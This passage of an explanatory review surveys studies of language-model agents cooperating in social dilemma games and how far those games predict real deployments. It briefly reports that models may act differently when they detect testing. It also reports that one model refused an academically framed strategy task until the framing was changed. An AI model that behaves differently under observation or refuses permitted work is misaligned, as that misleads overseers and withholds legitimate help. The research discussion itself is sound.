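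When asked which choice had the higher payoff, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually picked the right option and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly moved. Their cooperation looks more like a habit of contributing an equal share than a response to the situation. Owners might welcome this habit, but other people could find a way to exploit it.

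Safety training may also play a part. In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when they described the dilemma as a collaboration between academics. It stopped refusing when they changed the setting to commercial engineering.

A company's reputation for cooperative models is a poor predictor of how cooperative a particular model will be. GPT-4o did worst in the donor game, but its successor GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's prisoner's dilemma. The two Google models in that study differed about as much as models from different companies did.

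There is some evidence that models have more stable characters. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models split into egoists and altruists, and that this split persisted through every prompt change the researchers tried. This finding and the earlier one could both be true, since a model may have a stable tendency in one game that a blunt instruction or a different game overrides.

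### Is another prisoner's dilemma worth running?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025) argues that more tests of this kind are unlikely to help. The games are much simpler than real situations, and small changes in framing can alter the results. The prisoner's dilemma probably appears in the models' training data, and models may behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. They also aren't very strategic, so they might cooperate only because they miss opportunities to exploit others that a more capable model might notice.

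The foundation proposes measuring properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps promises even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, judges trustworthiness well or is easy to exploit. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, another version of the argument, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

Willis and colleagues (2026) defend simple games because such games test an agent's strategic choices without also testing whether it can operate a complicated environment. Their agents choose only between cooperating and defecting, so the researchers could check each strategy against every possible sequence of play in a short game. Developers can also read a written strategy and reject it before anyone uses it.

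The setting also has some real-world basis. Willis and colleagues describe AI assistants that share a limited online service and must each decide how heavily to use it for their own user. They report that programs collecting training data for language models have already overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites.

The criticism is convincing about levels of cooperation, since a 94% cooperation rate in a game doesn't show that deployed agents will cooperate 94% of the time. It is less convincing about comparisons within one experiment, where the models and prompts stay the same and only the group size or the possibility of gossip changes. The payoffs also offer an explanation for the differences that doesn't depend on what a model has read. The foundation itself accepts that simulations can test predictions about agents with known properties.

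Its point about weak strategic ability may matter less as models improve. The reasoning models in the gossip study already respond to incentives, although most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested in 2026 responded poorly. Many of the recent studies use small, cheap models, which are plausible choices for running many agents, but their results are weaker evidence about the most capable models.

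### What changes when people are present

None of these populations includes people, and models are poor substitutes for them. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same rules as Huynh and colleagues' study, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Most of the models contributed about the same at both risk levels.

Language-model agents can match people's average behavior in one setting but not in another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared how persistently agents and people cooperated in networks. The agents came close to the human result on a network where some members had more connections than others (0.60 against 0.62 for people), but not on a regular grid (0.61 against 0.72).

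People also know when they are dealing with a machine, and many exploit it. A cooperative agent that easily enters a population of aggressive programs might still lose money to American players in the one-shot Trust game. But a greedy agent might do more damage among people who have stopped retaliating after a friendly conversation, as some who chatted with GPT-5.2 appear to have done.

The simulated owners are also simpler than real ones. In the 2026 simulations by Willis and colleagues, users switch whenever they are persuaded by another setup's higher payoff, and neither loyalty nor the effort of switching holds them back. The Ontario households that turned on automatic thermostats rarely turned them off. If owners of AI assistants are as reluctant to change, both selfish and cooperative agents would spread more slowly than the simulations suggest.
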